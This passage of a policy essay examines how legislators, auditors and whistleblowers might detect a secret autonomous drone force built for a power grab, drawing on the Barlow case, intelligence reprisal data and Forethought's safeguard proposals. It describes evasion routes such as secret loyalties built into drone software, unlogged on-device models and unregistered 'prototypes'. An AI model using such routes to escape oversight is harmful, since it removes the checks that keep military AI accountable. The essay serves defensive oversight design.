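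These rules do not fit an unchecked automated force well. They define an urgent concern as a serious problem with an intelligence activity, but the drones may belong to the army. Soldiers have a separate law, and ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* explains that protections depend on whether a person is a civilian employee, a contractor or a member of the military. DeVine adds that the protections do not cover policy disputes. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. If it did, an engineer who reported that the drones needed only one approval might be objecting to a policy rather than reporting a violation.

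These rules do not protect a person who gives classified documents to a newspaper. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even the 2012 presidential directive against reprisals did not authorize such disclosures. Yet going to a newspaper worked for the Alabuga employee and for whoever told Folha about the Brazilian shaft.

Independent researchers, such as those who found China's missile silos, can publish without permission because they work from public evidence and have no security clearance to lose. Satellite images have changed what such groups can learn about nuclear programs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (2023), but the images do not show who commands a drone.

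A judge could order the government to produce its records, but only if someone with the right to sue asked, and under the Richardson ruling ordinary taxpayers do not have that right. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would harm national security. Both the whistleblower rules and this privilege affected Richard Barlow, who told members of Congress that an official was misleading them about Pakistan.

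### What happened to Richard Barlow

Barlow tracked Pakistan's nuclear purchases for the CIA. In July 1987 he went with General David Einsel, a senior intelligence official, to a top-secret briefing for a House subcommittee. Einsel gave answers about Pakistan that Barlow thought were wrong, and Barlow contradicted him in front of the members. Federal judge Bruggink wrote in *Barlow v. United States* that one of Barlow's superiors later testified that Barlow was right and that Einsel's error was not accidental. Written submissions to Congress eventually corrected Einsel's testimony.

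Barlow stayed at the CIA and was promoted. But in 1989, after he moved to the Pentagon, his supervisor proposed dismissing him, and the department suspended his security clearances. Bruggink thought one reason may have been the supervisor's fear that Barlow was about to discuss highly classified information with House staff without permission.

Investigators disagreed about whether this was a reprisal. A joint inquiry by inspectors general concluded that it was not, but GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997) found that the inquiry's report and files did not fully support this conclusion. In 2002 Bruggink found "no injustice" and said that any payment to Barlow would be a gratuity. He had not seen all the evidence, because the directors of the CIA and the NSA had invoked the state secrets privilege. He could not see any of the transcript of a 1989 House briefing, where much of the dispute began.

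The Federation of American Scientists (2007) says that later evidence corroborated Barlow's allegations about Pakistan's purchases and official attempts to conceal them. Barlow told the Indian news agency ANI that the government had returned his top secret clearance but not his job (*My life was destroyed for exposing Pakistan's nuclear secrets*, 2025).

Barlow's warning reached a committee of Congress, and the government corrected the testimony, yet American aid to Pakistan continued until 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The members who heard him could have pressed for a cutoff, but that would have meant giving up an important ally in a war many of them supported.

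### Whether the protections work now

Barlow's case is poor evidence about current law, because Congress and later presidents added most of today's protections after 1989. But their early results were also discouraging. *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* (Poulsen, 2018) describes memos from an unfinished official review. Between 2010 and 2016, six intelligence agencies received 190 complaints of reprisal, investigated 61, and decided one in the employee's favor, after 742 days.

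Some of the other complaints surely had no merit, so these figures do not give the number of people the agencies wrongly punished. An appeal could also succeed. After the Pentagon's inspector general rejected an NSA employee's complaint, a review panel sided with the employee, and the NSA's director fired the agency's own inspector general, who had retaliated against the employee.

However, a review panel can only recommend a remedy. The statute, as published by govinfo, requires the agency head to give the recommendation "full consideration" and to report within 90 days what was done in response. Inspectors general officially enforce the protections, but POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* argues that they lack the authority to make an agency correct a reprisal, and that the route to Congress is too burdensome.

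Employees may not know what protection they have, either. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) recommended that the Justice Department and the FBI make FBI staff more aware of their rights. Some people do recover what they lost, as Marcus Allen did. An FBI employee who testified to a House committee in 2023, he later got his security clearance back, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in Empower Oversight's *In The News*.

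### Rules that would give people something to report

Forethought wants legislatures to write safeguards into law, such as shared approval and limits on each commander's force. Congress could add them to its annual defense policy bill. If each officer could command at most 100 drones, a force of 10,000 would need at least 100 officers, any of whom might talk or refuse. An engineer who reported a drone without the required check would also be reporting a violation of law, and a new secretary could not remove the requirement by rescinding a directive. Forethought concedes that some of its rules might slow the military's adoption of AI. Shared approval can also delay a response to an attack.

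**Telling more legislators.** If all members of the defense committees learned of waived programs, more people could ask what the money was for. The notice they receive should also state whose approval each weapon needs, which the current notice doesn't have to do. The added risk of a leak depends on how many people already know. If everyone is equally likely to leak, telling 90 more people about a program that 2,000 already know about would raise the risk by about 4.5 percent, but if only 50 knew, the risk would nearly triple. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the smallest programs, which are also the hardest to detect by other means. A hostile executive could leave a program out of the notice or describe it falsely, although a false notice would give an insider a specific lie to report.

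**Security clearances for auditors.** Forethought proposes increasing GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security work. Auditors who could compare payments, ammunition records and deliveries across programs might notice explosives that no acknowledged unit had received. They would also be valuable targets for foreign spies, because they would see information that is normally kept in separate compartments. GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot legally dismiss its head on his own. But he could delay the auditors' clearances, and GAO cannot sue for records of activities that he designates as foreign intelligence. A commenter on Forethought's coup report also warned that leaders would use such safeguards to install allies as supervisors.

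**Keeping logs.** Written records could replace some of the witnesses lost to automation. Forethought proposes that the government log its use of AI and that software automatically report suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they produce written reasoning and records as they work. However, an enemy who stole the logs would learn a great deal about how the military operates, and a ruler could avoid logging by using small models that run inside the drones and record nothing. If an outside body held the logs, deletions would be easier to notice, but the logs would not reveal a system that the ruler had never connected.

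**Registering the weapons.** An office outside the executive could keep a register of every armed autonomous machine, with its serial number, its unit and the hash of its approved software. Any unregistered machine would be illegal, so an inspector who found a crate of them would not have to prove who controlled them. Evidence from storage sites and test ranges would therefore be far more useful. But an enemy who stole the register would learn the size and organization of the force. Officials could also avoid registering machines by calling them prototypes, or by claiming that humans piloted them and installing autonomous software later. As with Iraq's declared nuclear material, the register would cover only what the government admitted to having, until someone found the rest.

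**Using several suppliers.** If three independent companies each provided the software for a third of the drones, the head of one company who built in a secret loyalty would control only a third of the fleet. More engineers would also know how the command systems should work, and each company could check the others' code. But more companies would hold military secrets, and the drones might work together less well. This would offer less protection against a president, who could choose three loyal companies or have a government laboratory install the final update. The companies might never find out, because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how customers use their systems.

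The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses ways for outsiders to check claims about advanced AI, including audits, software records, devices built into the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. These would mainly strengthen the evidence from sites and computing. The board warns that even the location or capacity of a computing center can reveal strategic information, and that an operator can avoid some checks by renting computers in another country. Some experts think devices that rival states could trust would take as little as two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others think they are impossible. A hostile government could also refuse entry or control where visitors went, as Israel did at Dimona.

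### Is obstruction a warning?

All these measures need the cooperation of the executive, which drafts the notices, grants the clearances, and gives overseers access to logs and sites. A leader who intended to seize power would refuse to cooperate, so the measures would fail when the country needed them.

Defenders of the measures can reply that a minister who refuses to let the registrar into a locked hangar draws attention to it. Without a register, a legislator would have no particular reason to worry about the hangar.

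Honest governments often don't cooperate, which weakens the reply. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers* notes that presidents and Congress have frequently clashed over information. Presidents invoke various privileges to withhold it, and officials may fear leaks, embarrassment or extra work. In 2025 the Pentagon reportedly classified a spending plan that covered barracks. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years after he had lost his weapons.

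Even insiders may be unable to tell why an official blocked an inquiry. In 2017, the acting inspector general for the intelligence agencies learned that one of his inspectors was suing the CIA over an alleged reprisal. He removed the inspector, which few people objected to because the lawsuit was a conflict of interest, but he also halted the whole review of reprisals that Poulsen described. A former deputy head of the office said that one person could hardly have tainted a report based on verifiable numbers, and some former officials thought the lawsuit was a pretext for halting the review.

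A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of a secret program when innocent governments rarely refuse the same thing. Suppose one in 100 governments with large drone fleets is secretly building an unchecked force. The refusal rates below are invented, and Bayes' rule gives the last column.

| What the government refuses | Guilty governments that refuse | Innocent governments that refuse | Chance that a refusing government is guilty |
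|---|---|---|---|
| Some request from its overseers | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| A narrow test of the authorization check | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| The same test, where refusals have become routine | 80% | 20% | 4% |

Obstruction in general is almost worthless as a warning sign, but refusing a test that an honest government could easily accept is a fairly good one. Overseers should therefore ask for very little, for example only to see whether a drone rejects an order that lacks an approval, without learning its range or how it chooses targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a method called confidential computing that might help test the software. Both sides inspect the test program and keep their own data private, and each learns only the result. The board doubts that this method is secure against every state.

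The last row of the table shows how a patient executive could defeat the warning by refusing every such test for several years, always with a plausible excuse, until people stopped noticing. Congress could make this harder by deciding in advance that payments for new drones would stop automatically whenever the government refused a test, without anyone having to prove why it refused. A 29 percent chance of guilt would justify pausing deliveries, which does little harm and is easy to reverse, though it would not justify an invasion. The pause would have to come early, because a ruler who already had a thousand finished drones might not need more.
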